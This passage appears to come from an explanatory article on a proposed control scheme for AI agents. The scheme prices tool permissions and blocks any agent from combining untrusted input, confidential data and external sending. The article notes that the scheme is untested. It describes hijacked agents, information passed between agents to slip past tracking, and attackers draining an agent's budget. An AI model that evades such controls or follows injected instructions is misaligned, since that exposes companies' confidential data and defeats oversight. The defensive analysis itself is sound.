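With one of the three properties, *φ* is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. With two, the multiplier is 3. The system never grants the third. If the invented company's agent reads a customer's email and then borrows the right to read confidential contracts, it can't send email outside the company. This holds even after it gives back that right, because the contracts' text may still be in its memory. The restriction lasts until the company ends the session and discards everything the agent has read.

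This would improve on a simple time limit, which doesn't depend on what the agent has already read, but it would also restrict a lot of ordinary work. An agent that answers customers' emails by looking up their contracts needs all three properties, so the company would have to split the job between separate sessions or have a person send the replies. Splitting the job isn't necessarily safe either. Parkinson and colleagues note that the system can't follow information that one agent passes to an unrelated one.

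The prices may not influence the agent much. Many models choose stronger tools than they need, and Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a model has no inherent reason to save its budget. A hijacked agent has even less reason to, so a program outside the agent has to enforce the budget and the forbidden combinations. An attacker might also make the agent waste its budget, leaving it unable to finish legitimate work. Parkinson and colleagues describe the system but haven't tested it, and they say it's still unclear how well it would work in practice.
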